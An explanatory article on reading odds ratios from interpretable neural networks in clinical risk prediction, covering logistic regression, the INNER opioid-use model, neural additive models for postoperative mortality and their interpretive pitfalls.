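# Odds ratios from interpretable neural networks in clinical risk prediction

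## Odds, odds ratios and readable neural networks

A clinical risk prediction model calculates the probability of an event, such as death in hospital, from facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and diagnosis. Traditionally, these models used logistic regression, a statistical method that assigns a number to each predictor, and clinicians have learned to read those numbers as odds ratios. Neural networks can also predict risk, with fewer assumptions about how the predictors affect it, but an ordinary network has no single number for the effect of age or of blood pressure. Some researchers have therefore built networks with a restricted structure, so that part of what they learn can still be read as odds or odds ratios.

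### Risk, odds and log-odds

Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods*, simulated 400 patients who needed a machine to take over the work of the heart and lungs after cardiac surgery. Some had received a transplant and the rest had undergone other heart operations.

| Operation | Died | Survived | Risk of death | Odds of death | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
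| Transplant | 91 | 63 | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.37 |
| Other cardiac surgery | 182 | 64 | 0.74 | 2.84 | 1.05 |

The risk is the number of deaths divided by the number of patients, which is 91/154 in the transplant group. The odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, which is 91/63 in the same group. If $p$ is the risk, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. A risk of one half corresponds to odds of 1, and the odds grow without limit as the risk approaches 1.

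The odds ratio compares two groups by dividing one group's odds by the other's. With transplant patients as the reference group, the baseline odds are 1.44 and the odds for other surgery are 2.84, so the odds ratio is 2.84/1.44 = 1.97. The odds nearly double, but the risk rises by only about a quarter, from 59% to 74%.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a risk of one half, negative below it and positive above it. They are useful because they turn multiplication of odds into addition. The log-odds of the two groups differ by 1.05 − 0.37 = 0.68, so the odds ratio is $e^{0.68} = 1.97$.

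### Logistic regression

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a sum with one term for each predictor:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log-odds for a patient whose predictors all equal zero. Each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in log-odds when $x_j$ increases by one unit and the other predictors stay fixed, so $e^{\beta_j}$ is the odds ratio for that increase. If $s$ is the sum of the intercept and the terms $\beta_j x_j$, the predicted risk is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

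If the model for the simulated patients has a single predictor, coded 0 for a transplant and 1 for other surgery, the intercept is 0.37, the coefficient is 0.68, and the formula reproduces the table. With age as the predictor, the intercept refers to a patient aged zero, which has no clinical meaning in this group. Analysts often subtract a typical age first so that the intercept describes a patient of that age.

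In a model with several predictors, each odds ratio compares patients who are alike on all the others, so it can change when predictors are added or removed. When Sidebotham and Jones fitted a model with age, sex, type of surgery and chronic kidney disease together, the odds ratio for other surgery rose from 1.97 to 2.26, and the odds ratio for kidney disease fell from 2.03 to 1.42 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 2.30, which includes no association). They had constructed the data so that kidney disease was more common among older patients, so the odds ratio for kidney disease on its own had included some of the effect of age.

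Age had an odds ratio of 1.04 per year in that model, which compounds to about 1.48 over ten years. The model's formula forces this ten-year multiplier to be the same from age 30 to 40 as from 70 to 80, regardless of the patient data.

### What a neural network adds and loses

A neural network for a yes-or-no outcome usually ends in the same formula as logistic regression, a sum on the log-odds scale, but the predictors pass through hidden units before they reach the sum. Each hidden unit takes a weighted mixture of the predictors and applies a nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts all the weights together to fit the observed outcomes. *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network* (Lee, Samad and colleagues, 2021), which predicts death in hospital after surgery, gives blood pressure as a case where this helps. Very low and very high pressure are both dangerous during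 an operation, but in a logistic regression with one term for mean pressure, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as pressure increases. An analyst who suspects a curved relationship can divide pressure into bands and give each band a coefficient. A network can learn the curve without the bands, and it can also learn interactions, such as an age effect that is steeper in patients with kidney disease.

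Unlike logistic regression, a neural network has no single weight for a predictor such as blood pressure. Each predictor affects the outcome through many weights, and its influence depends on the values of the other predictors. Networks trained on the same data can also have quite different weights but give very similar predictions, according to *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinical researchers. Exponentiating one of these weights therefore does not give an odds ratio for any predictor.

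### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

One remedy is to restrict the network before training. In *Deep interpretable ensembles*, Kook, Götschi and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable if its structure is transparent, for instance a sum of terms, and its parameters have a meaning of their own, such as the logarithm of an odds ratio. Such a model might pass a scan through an unrestricted network and add the output to age multiplied by an ordinary coefficient, whose exponential is still an odds ratio. Other designs compute a separate odds ratio for each patient.

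The alternative is to leave the network opaque and study its predictions. To make a partial dependence plot for age, for example, researchers set the age of every patient in the data to 40, run the patients through the network and average the predictions, then repeat this at 41, 42 and so on. A method called LIME works on one patient at a time. It fits a simple model, often linear, to the network's predictions for similar patients and uses that model's weights as the explanation. When *Opening the black box of neural networks* applied LIME to a network trained on artificial patients, age under 61 counted towards survival and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure counted towards death.

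That is useful, but it describes an approximation. The same tutorial plotted the predicted outcome against white cell count with the other predictors held at six levels, from their minimum to their maximum. The relationship varied widely across those levels, which a single averaged curve would have hidden.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that medicine should not settle for approximate explanations of a network. An explanation that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, she argues, so any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. One that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even when it gives the same answer as the network, it may use different predictors. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use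 to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a nonlinear way that the linear model missed.

She also makes a practical argument that applies easily to a hospital ward. People who use a risk score often know something that isn't in the database. If they can see which predictors the model uses, they can judge whether their extra knowledge should change the estimate. With an opaque model, they may count the same fact twice or wrongly assume that the model already includes it.

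Explanations fitted after training are still useful. They need no change to the network, so they work on a model that a hospital already runs. They also work on images, where a coefficient for a single pixel would mean little. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* recommends them for auditing and monitoring, to catch a system's flaws and biases. This seems sensible. A doctor deciding about one patient needs more than a rough explanation, but a rough one can be enough to alert an auditor that a network relies on the corner of an X-ray, which is worth investigating.

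A third position is that a model need not be readable if it is well validated. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the dispute and found no consensus and no trend over time. Opponents of requiring explainability point out that doctors prescribe lithium and acetaminophen without fully knowing how they work, because experience and trials show that they do. On this view, a hospital should judge a network by the same kind of evidence, and choosing a less accurate model because it is readable means accepting missed diagnoses. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. *To explain or not to explain* cites some experimental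 evidence that explanations can make it harder for users to recognise a wrong prediction.

One objection is that the results of drug trials generalize to new settings better than networks do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. They answer that this is a reason to test the network on the right patients, since a readable model can fail in the same way, and I think most statisticians would agree. But they find the case against opaque systems compelling when those systems act without a clinician.

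In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give a different reply. A prediction helps only if a clinician acts on it, and clinicians may ignore or misapply output they cannot interpret, so they argue that a slightly less accurate readable model could do patients more good. One sign of this problem is a hospital's sepsis alert, cited by Lee and colleagues. Six hours after the alert, only 16% of staff found it helpful, and 9% said it had changed how they managed the patient. Their most common suggestion was to show which factors had led to the alert. This is good evidence of what clinicians want, but only a comparison of outcomes could show whether patients would have done better.

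### Ranking patients and stating their risks

One of the two properties to check in a model's predictions is ranking, which the C-statistic measures. Among all pairs of patients in which one had the event and the other did not, the C-statistic is the proportion in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often abbreviated to AUC or AUROC.

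On this measure, a neural network can be readable without performing much worse. Lee and colleagues' readable network scored 0.921, against 0.912 for logistic regression on the same predictors. Earlier machine-learning models for the task, some of them opaque, scored between 0.87 and 0.93, though not all on the same data. The test set held only 87 deaths and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the network may be no better than logistic regression. This fits Rudin's argument that with structured data and meaningful predictors, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

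The C-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model that has a C-statistic of 0.91. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the C-statistic unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

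Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation study in two million patients that compared two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, NICE Framingham and QRISK2-2011. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better (C-statistic 0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risks, whereas QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

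A model can have accurate odds ratios and still be poorly calibrated. Adding 1 to the intercept of the one-predictor surgery model raises the predicted risks to 80% and 89%, when the true risks are 59% and 74%, but leaves the odds ratio at 1.97 and the ranking unchanged. Yet researchers omit calibration more often than any other performance measure when they report machine-learning models, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

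### Three questions to put to a coefficient

One of the curves that Lee and colleagues' network learned looks odd because fewer hours under anaesthesia added more to the predicted risk of death.

- **How does the model use this predictor?** A readable network answers this exactly. With the other inputs fixed, a shorter time under anaesthesia raises the log-odds by the amount on the curve.
- **What would happen if we changed it?** The curve cannot answer this, and no anaesthetist would keep a patient under for another hour on the strength of it.
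- **Does it hold for my patients?** Lee and colleagues used records from a single institution between 2013 and 2016, and they warn that the patterns may not carry over to hospitals with other standards of care. To find out, a hospital needs data on its own patients.

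## Building a network that gives each patient an odds ratio

A logistic regression with one term for pain applies the same odds ratio for pain to every patient. But some surgical patients may take opioids when they have little pain, and others only when it is severe. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell these patients apart before surgery because earlier studies had linked preoperative opioid use to worse outcomes and higher opioid demand afterwards. Their paper, *Individualized Risk Assessment of Preoperative Opioid Use by Interpretable Neural Network Regression*, introduces interpretable neural network regression (INNER), which keeps the logistic formula but uses neural networks to compute the intercept and slope for each patient.

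### The equation and how to read it

Let $Y$ be 1 if a patient uses opioids before surgery and 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be the patient's pain score, from 0 to 10, and let $Z$ be the patient's other characteristics, such as age, smoking and anxiety. The model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a(Z) + b(Z)\,X$$

One network takes $Z$ and outputs the intercept $a(Z)$, and a second takes the same $Z$ and outputs the slope $b(Z)$. Statisticians have used models of this kind, called varying-coefficient models, since the 1990s. The older fitting methods work poorly when the coefficients depend on more than a few characteristics, which is why Sun and colleagues used networks.

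For a patient with no pain, the second term vanishes and the log-odds are $a(Z)$, so $e^{a(Z)}$ is that patient's baseline odds. If the same patient's pain score rises from $x$ to $x+1$, the odds change by the factor

$$\frac{e^{a(Z)+b(Z)(x+1)}}{e^{a(Z)+b(Z)x}} = e^{b(Z)}$$

The patient-specific odds ratio for one point of pain is $e^b$. If the networks output $a = -2.12$ and $b = 0.27$, the baseline odds are 0.12 and the odds ratio is 1.31. At a pain score of 5, the odds are $0.12 \times 1.31^5 = 0.46$. The paper's names for the two quantities are Baseline Opioid Tendency and Pain-induced Opioid Tendency, although nothing in the equation shows that pain induces the opioid use.

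The starting value $x$ cancels from the ratio only because $X$ enters the equation linearly. In an unrestricted network, the step from 2 to 3 could multiply the odds by a different amount from the step from 7 to 8, so each patient would have ten odds ratios instead of one. The slope network also must not take $X$ as an input. Suppose it took the pain score as an input and learned $b = 0.05X$. At a pain score of 4, $e^b$ would be 1.22, but the log-odds would be $0.05X^2$, so the step from 4 to 5 would multiply the odds by 1.57.

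INNER assumes that each one-point increase in pain multiplies a given patient's odds by the same factor. With an odds ratio of 1.31, going from no pain to the worst pain, ten points higher, multiplies the odds by about 15. The model therefore cannot represent a patient who takes nothing until the pain passes 6 and then starts. The model builder must also choose $X$ before training. Sun and colleagues note that the formula extends to several such predictors, each with its own slope.

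### Loss, training and architecture

INNER uses the same loss as logistic regression, the cross-entropy. If $p$ is the predicted risk, a patient who uses opioids adds $-\log p$ to the loss, and a patient who does not adds $-\log(1-p)$. An opioid user with a predicted risk of 0.8 adds 0.22, and one with a predicted risk of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to reduce the total.

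The derivative of this loss is $p - Y$ with respect to $a(Z)$ and $(p - Y)X$ with respect to $b(Z)$. Patients with a pain score of 0 therefore contribute nothing to training the slope network, and patients in severe pain contribute most for a given error $p - Y$. The baseline odds are an extrapolation for any kind of patient who rarely reports low pain.

For the opioid data, the two networks had the same layout but separate weights. Each had a layer of 250 hidden units, a layer of 125, and a single output unit that could take any positive or negative value. Sun and colleagues trained them by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each batch of 64 patients. They set aside 30% of the patients to check for overfitting, and the algorithm stops if the loss on those patients exceeds the training loss by more than 0.01. Overfitting is a danger because the connections between the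 two hidden layers alone account for 62,500 weights across the two networks, nearly twice the number of patients.

They chose this layout after trying two to five layers, with 125, 250 or 500 units in the first layer. The layout made little difference to how well the network ranked patients by risk. The larger layouts they report results for had C-statistics of 0.77 or 0.78, and changing the learning rate, batch size or starting weights left the C-statistic at about 0.78. They do not report whether individual patients' odds ratios were equally stable, and two networks can rank patients equally well while giving the same patient different odds ratios.

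### Tests on simulated patients

Sun and colleagues first simulated data from a model whose intercept was the sine of a weighted sum of the characteristics and whose slope was the cosine of another weighted sum. With 16 characteristics, 40,000 simulated patients and a strong signal, INNER and an unrestricted network both had a C-statistic of 0.96. A logistic regression with interactions between $X$ and $Z$ scored 0.50, the same as guessing, because its intercept and slope are linear in the characteristics and cannot fit the sine and cosine.

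The restricted structure helped most when data were scarce. With 18 characteristics and 20,000 patients, INNER scored 0.92 and the unrestricted network scored 0.84. With 5,000 patients, the scores fell to 0.70 for INNER and 0.63 for the unrestricted network.

In a second experiment, the true model broke INNER's assumption by including the square root of a term in $X$. INNER still matched the unrestricted network, with a C-statistic of 0.97 when the signal was strong. This supports INNER's predictions but not its odds ratios. When the effect of one more unit of $X$ depends on the starting value, no single odds ratio is correct for a patient, but INNER still produces one, and the C-statistic does not reveal the problem. Even in the first experiment, where every simulated patient's true slope was available, the paper reports only C-statistics and not how close the estimated slopes were to the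 true ones.

### The opioid study

The real data came from the Analgesic Outcomes Study at the University of Michigan, which recruited 34,186 patients before surgery. Of these, 7,894 (23%) had used opioids. The model had sixteen predictors, counting the pain score:

- age, sex, race and body mass index
- tobacco, alcohol and illicit drug use
- sleep apnea, depression, anxiety and satisfaction with life
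- the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) score for overall physical condition, and the Charlson index of chronic disease
- the Fibromyalgia Survey Score, which measures a tendency to widespread pain
- the part of the body due for surgery

About 20% of patients had at least one missing value, which Sun and colleagues replaced with the mean or the most common answer.

INNER and the unrestricted network both averaged a C-statistic of 0.78 over 100 random splits into training and test patients. Requiring an interpretable slope for pain therefore barely affected how well the model ranked patients by risk, although two larger versions of the unrestricted network reached 0.79.

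Sun and colleagues found unusual patients by using the local false discovery rate for each of the two estimates. This rate is the estimated probability that a value belongs to the main bulk of its distribution. They labelled values in the tails high or low if the rate was under 0.2. The table gives each group's mean baseline odds and odds ratio, and the pain score at which its average predicted risk passes 50%.

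| Baseline odds | Odds ratio for pain | Patients | Mean baseline odds | Mean odds ratio | Pain score where risk passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | 4,889 | 0.14 | 1.13 | Never |
| Normal | Normal | 25,581 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 8.6 |
| Normal | High | 3,597 | 0.09 | 1.54 | 6.3 |
| High | Low | 67 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 6.0 |
| High | Normal | 46 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| High | High | 6 | 0.94 | 1.79 | 0.2 |

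Sun and colleagues treat the top two rows as low risk, the middle two as moderate and the bottom two as high. Having two numbers per patient helps distinguish the middle rows, where patients reach a 50% risk at about the same pain score. Patients in the third row start with low odds that climb steeply with pain, while those in the fourth start with high odds that barely change. A surgeon might want to discuss pain control with patients in the third row and ask those in the fourth why they take opioids at all. One benign explanation is that the opioids are working, so the patient reports little pain.

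High baseline odds were rare, with only 119 patients in the last three rows. Outside these extremes, patients differed much more in baseline odds than in odds ratio. Typical baseline odds were 0.26 for patients with obesity, sleep apnea, poor physical condition and high fibromyalgia scores, and 0.07 for Black male patients under 20. Both groups had a typical odds ratio of 1.34, close to the 1.30 for the whole cohort.

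### Weaknesses of the study

The biggest gap is that no patient's baseline odds or odds ratio comes with an interval. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to quantify the uncertainty is still unknown. The false discovery rate compares a patient's estimate with other patients' estimates, so it doesn't show how much that estimate would change if the networks were trained on a different sample. An odds ratio of 1.79 in a group of six patients could reflect real sensitivity to pain or an artifact of the fit.

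The comparison with logistic regression is also hard to trust. Its C-statistic depends on which of the paper's tables one reads:

| Training data | Logistic regression | INNER | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, 23% opioid users (appendix) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Balanced, 50% opioid users (appendix) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Balanced, 50% opioid users (main text) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

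The last two rows give identical sensitivity, specificity and standard errors for logistic regression, so they seem to describe the same experiment, and either 0.73 or 0.76 is probably a misprint. The 0.62 is surprisingly low. Opioid users had a mean pain score of 5.39 and non-users 2.55, with standard deviations of about 2.6. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, ranking patients by pain alone would give a C-statistic of about 0.78. A logistic regression that includes pain should not do far worse than that, which suggests that something went wrong in the fitting.

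The logistic regression includes interactions between pain and every other characteristic, so it also gives each patient an odds ratio. It has far fewer coefficients than the networks, and standard software supplies their confidence intervals. The study does not show that the networks predict better than a well-fitted version of this regression. Anyone planning to build an INNER model should fit the regression first.

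The paper does not report calibration, but the average can be checked roughly. Baseline odds of 0.12 and an odds ratio of 1.31 give a risk of 22% at the cohort's mean pain score of 3.2, close to the 23% of patients who used opioids. This suggests that the reported odds come from networks trained on the original mix of patients, since balanced training would have inflated them. This check does not test whether the higher and lower predicted risks were accurate. The study also has no external validation, because all the test patients came from the same cohort as the training patients.

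Some descriptions of the risk groups should also be read with care. Sun and colleagues report that African Americans make up about 17% of the high-risk group and only 5% of the low-risk group. The 17% is 9 of 52 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, which doesn't account for error in assigning patients to the group. Race alone explained 0.2% of the variation in log baseline odds and 0.03% of the variation in the log odds ratio. Sun and colleagues also write that high-risk patients tend to have higher fibromyalgia scores than low-risk patients, but the group means work out to 4.7 and 4.8. They report that the fibromyalgia and ASA scores explain the most variation in baseline odds, at 9% and 8%, but their table lists 17% for tobacco use.

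### Other ways to let coefficients vary

*Simultaneous Selection and Inference for Varying Coefficients With Zero Regions* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with INNER, fits a simpler model to patients from the same study. Its coefficients depend on body mass index alone, through smooth curves instead of networks. The outcome is the daily opioid dose, so the coefficients are not log odds ratios, but each has a confidence interval at every body mass index. An ordinary curve-fitting method estimated that poor physical condition lowered opioid use in patients with an index above 43, which Yang and colleagues consider biologically implausible. Their own method estimated no effect there, and its intervals were wide around the boundaries of such no-effect regions, a sign that few patients had an index above 40. INNER handles fifteen characteristics at once but does not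 show where its estimates rest on few patients.

The coefficient can also change in steps. The tree-structured models in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom* (2026) start with one fixed coefficient per predictor. The algorithm then looks for a useful split, for example one slope for pain up to age 40 and another above it, and repeats the search. A clinician can see which patients get which odds ratio, though a patient's odds ratio may change abruptly when they cross an age cutoff.

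Some networks are designed to be similarly simple. In *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (2026), one sub-network identifies which of several contexts a case belongs to, and another applies the linear regression for that context. *The Contextual Lasso* (2023) describes a network that can set a coefficient to exactly zero for some cases and not for others. In a logistic model, a zero coefficient would give an odds ratio of exactly 1, so the clinician could ignore that predictor for those patients.

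*An Interpretable Neural Network for Parameter Inference* (2021) provides the best evidence that such networks can recover the right coefficients. With 1,000 simulated observations, its estimated coefficient curves closely matched the true ones, a comparison that INNER's simulations did not make. LIME and a related method, SHAP, did much worse at explaining a network fitted to the same data, even though that network predicted about equally well. The simulation had a continuous outcome and a model of the right form, so it shows what is possible under good conditions.

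### Progress towards intervals

Economists who use the same design have found a way to calculate confidence intervals for averages. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) feeds the hidden layers into a layer of coefficients, which then enter a model of a yes-or-no choice, much as in INNER. Its method corrects for errors in the estimated coefficients when calculating a quantity such as expected profit. Without this correction, the intervals are valid only under strong conditions that deep networks are unlikely to meet, according to *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024). A hospital could use this approach to calculate an interval for the average log odds ratio for pain, but not for an individual patient's odds ratio.

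Meng and Li (2025), the latter of whom coauthored INNER, calculate an interval for an individual patient's risk in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*. They train many networks on random subsamples of the patients, average the networks' outputs, and use the variation among them to calculate the interval. In their logistic simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true risk 92% to 95% of the time, but they were wide, with an average width of 26 to 31 percentage points for 700 patients. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of networks has to grow with the number of patients, and the simulations used 1,400 networks.

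An odds ratio compares two risks whose errors are related, so an interval for each risk alone is not enough to give an interval for the ratio. For survival models, *Beyond Consistency* (2026) gives intervals for the log-hazard ratio between two patient profiles, where the hazard is the rate of events among patients who have not yet had one. The same calculation on the log-odds scale, for two profiles that differ only by one point of pain, would give an interval for INNER's $b(Z)$, but its coverage would need testing before anyone relied on it in patient care.

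## Building a network that adds up separate effects

INNER lets the odds ratio for pain differ between patients but not along the pain scale. An additive network instead learns a separate curve for each predictor and uses the same curves for every patient, so ten more years of age can matter more at 70 than at 30. Researchers have extended the design to images, clinical notes and pairs of predictors, and each extension changes how the model can be interpreted.

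### One curve for each predictor

*Neural Additive Models* (2020) introduced the basic design. With $D$ predictors, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D)$$

Each $f_j$ is a small neural network whose only input is $x_j$. A plot of its output against $x_j$ is the shape function for that predictor. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. Statisticians have long fitted versions with curved shape functions, called generalized additive models. These often use splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces.

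The height of a curve at one value means nothing by itself. Adding 0.5 to $f_1$ everywhere and subtracting 0.5 from $b_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Differences along a curve do have a meaning. If two patients have the values $a$ and $b$ on predictor $j$ and are alike on all the others, the intercept and the other terms cancel:

$$\frac{\text{odds at } a}{\text{odds at } b} = e^{f_j(a)-f_j(b)}$$

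If the age curve is 0.9 at age 80 and 0.2 at age 60, the odds ratio for age 80 versus age 60 is $e^{0.7} = 2.01$. For patients who differ on several predictors, the reader adds the differences and exponentiates the total.

Training adjusts all the small networks together, usually with the cross-entropy loss. A network with a single input can easily fit noise, and *Neural Additive Models* uses hidden units that tend to produce jagged curves. To smooth the curves, the paper's training procedure penalizes large weights and switches off random hidden units at each step. It also penalizes large outputs, so a curve stays near zero unless the data clearly support a larger effect. This pulls odds ratios towards 1, most strongly where there are few patients. The procedure also sometimes switches off a predictor's entire network, because the model can shift an effect between correlated predictors with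 little change in its predictions, a problem known as concurvity.

The design is still in clinical use. *DeepGAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to diagnosing depression, and *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* applied it to predicting deaths in the year after a transplant.

### Reading the postoperative mortality network

Lee and colleagues built their network from the records of 59,985 patients who had surgery under general anaesthesia at the University of California, Los Angeles. Of these, 476 died in hospital. The full model has 86 predictors, including age, blood pressure, drug doses, 33 types of operation, and the number of minutes that mean arterial pressure was below each of six cutoffs from 40 to 65 mmHg.

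Each continuous predictor passes through its own layer of 50 hidden units and then through an output unit that can only take values between −1 and 1. The final layer multiplies each output by a weight $w$ and adds up the results. A continuous predictor therefore cannot change the log-odds by more than $2|w|$, which caps its odds ratio at $e^{2|w|}$. Yes-or-no predictors skip the hidden units and get an ordinary coefficient.

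For two patients who died, the paper lists the ten largest contributions to the log-odds. These five predictors are on both lists:

| Predictor | Patient 1 | Contribution | Patient 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial line | Yes | 0.993 | Yes | 0.993 |
| Lowest diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 22 | 0.269 | 19 | 0.271 |
| Age | 81 | 0.259 | 69 | 0.094 |
| Lowest mean pressure (mmHg) | 30 | 0.122 | 17 | 0.132 |
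| Average diastolic pressure, last 10 minutes (mmHg) | 74 | 0.060 | 72 | 0.043 |

The two ages are points on the same curve, so the odds ratio for age 81 against age 69 is $e^{0.259-0.094} = 1.18$.

The contribution of the arterial line, a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously, is harder to interpret. If the model codes it as 0 or 1, the odds ratio is $e^{0.993} = 2.70$. But Lee and colleagues report that they rescaled every predictor to a mean of zero. About 18% of patients had a line, so after rescaling, the contribution for a patient without one would be −0.22 instead of 0. The difference would then be 1.21 and the odds ratio 3.35. A list of contributions is not enough to tell which odds ratio is right, so anyone who publishes one should also give the contribution at a stated reference value.

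The order of the list has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the predictors that contributed most to a high risk. Age is eighth on the second patient's list, but adding 0.3 to the age curve and subtracting 0.3 from the intercept would move age to third without changing any prediction. Centring each curve on its average over the training patients would make the order independent of such shifts, and each contribution would then show how far the patient is from that average.

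Some of the curves are hard to interpret alone. A low minimum diastolic pressure raises the predicted risk, but so does a high average diastolic pressure. Both added to the first patient's score, with 0.269 from a minimum of 22 mmHg and 0.234 from an average of 68 mmHg. The six counts of minutes are even harder to interpret separately because, with the other counts fixed, one more minute below 40 mmHg means one fewer minute between 40 and 45. To find the odds ratio for an extra minute at 38 mmHg, the reader has to add up the differences on all six curves, along with any change in the averages.

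Because deaths were rare, Lee and colleagues made each death count 100 times as much as a survival in the loss. This makes the network's predicted odds about 100 times too high, mostly by adding $\ln 100 = 4.6$ to the intercept, so it affects the predicted risks more than the odds ratios. A patient with a true risk of 0.8% would get a predicted risk of about 45%. Subtracting 4.6 from the intercept would roughly correct this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

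### Adding pairs of predictors

A purely additive model cannot represent an age effect that is steeper in patients with kidney disease. A common remedy is to add terms that depend on two predictors at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A heat map can display each pairwise term, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes. But the age curve no longer gives the odds ratio for age. If age interacts with kidney function $z$, the odds ratio between ages $a$ and $b$ is

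$$e^{f_1(a)-f_1(b)+f_{12}(a,z)-f_{12}(b,z)}$$

The reader has to combine the curve with every heat map that involves age. A model can have many heat maps, since 10 predictors form 45 pairs and 86 form 3,655. Lee and colleagues left pairs out of their model to keep it easy to read.

The split between curves and heat maps is also arbitrary, because any function of age can move from the age curve into the age-by-kidney heat map without changing a prediction. The model builder has to fix the split with a rule, such as requiring every heat map to average to zero along each row and column, before anyone interprets the age curve.

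Leaving out an interaction can be misleading too. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome followed a straight line in one predictor, plus or minus a wave in the same predictor, depending on a second predictor. A neural additive model learned a nearly straight line because the two waves cancel on average, so anyone reading its curve would have concluded that there was no wave.

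One design gives each predictor several networks, called experts, and a gate that weights the experts according to all the other predictors. The plot for a predictor shows a band between the lowest and highest expert, and a penalty controls how wide the band can be. On two intensive care datasets, this design matched the C-statistics of models with pairwise terms, with only one plot per predictor to inspect. However, the plot doesn't show where in the band a particular patient falls, because that depends on the gate. A wide band means that no single odds ratio applies, but it doesn't show which other predictors are responsible.

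Another approach is to allow only a few pairwise interactions. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit a large pretrained model to the data, find the interactions it uses most often, and add up to eight of them to an additive model. Across 79 small datasets, this generally improved predictions more than the standard selection method. The selected interactions were less stable than the predictions. When eight interactions were selected using 200 samples, 82% matched those selected using 500, compared with 55% for the standard method. A clinician should therefore not treat a selected pair as a finding about the disease.

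Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that heat maps are often too irregular to check against medical knowledge. His model limits each pairwise term to a single smooth peak or valley and learns which pairs to use. With 15 such terms, it had a C-statistic of 0.824 on a diabetes survey of 70,692 people, compared with 0.831 for an additive model with unrestricted pairs and 0.825 for ordinary logistic regression. The simple shapes are easier to audit than unrestricted ones, but on these data the model ranked people no better than logistic regression, which is even easier to audit. Koike also had to train each model ten times and keep the best run because the result depended on the starting values.

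### Combining a scan with ordinary coefficients

For scans, a semi-structured model combines one unrestricted network for the whole image with ordinary coefficients for predictors such as age. Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes*, developed a version for outcomes with ordered categories, such as full recovery, disability and death. If $Y$ is the category, numbered from best to worst, their model is

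$$P(Y \le k) = \text{expit}\big(t_k - x^\top\beta - \eta(\text{image})\big)$$

Here $\text{expit}$ converts log-odds into a probability, as in logistic regression, $x^\top\beta$ is the sum of the tabular predictors, each multiplied by its coefficient, and $\eta$ is the output of the image network. The thresholds $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ mark the boundaries between categories. A yes-or-no outcome has only one threshold, so the model is a logistic regression with an extra term for the image.

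The odds of a category worse than $k$ are

$$\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = e^{x^\top\beta + \eta(\text{image}) - t_k}$$

If one predictor $x_j$ rises by one unit and the image stays the same, every term except $\beta_j$ cancels from the ratio of the odds. So $e^{\beta_j}$ is an odds ratio, and it is the same at every boundary. With $\beta_j = 0.7$, the odds of disability or death roughly double, and so do the odds of death. Using the same odds ratio at every boundary is called the proportional odds assumption, and it fails if, for example, a predictor raises the risk of disability but not of death.

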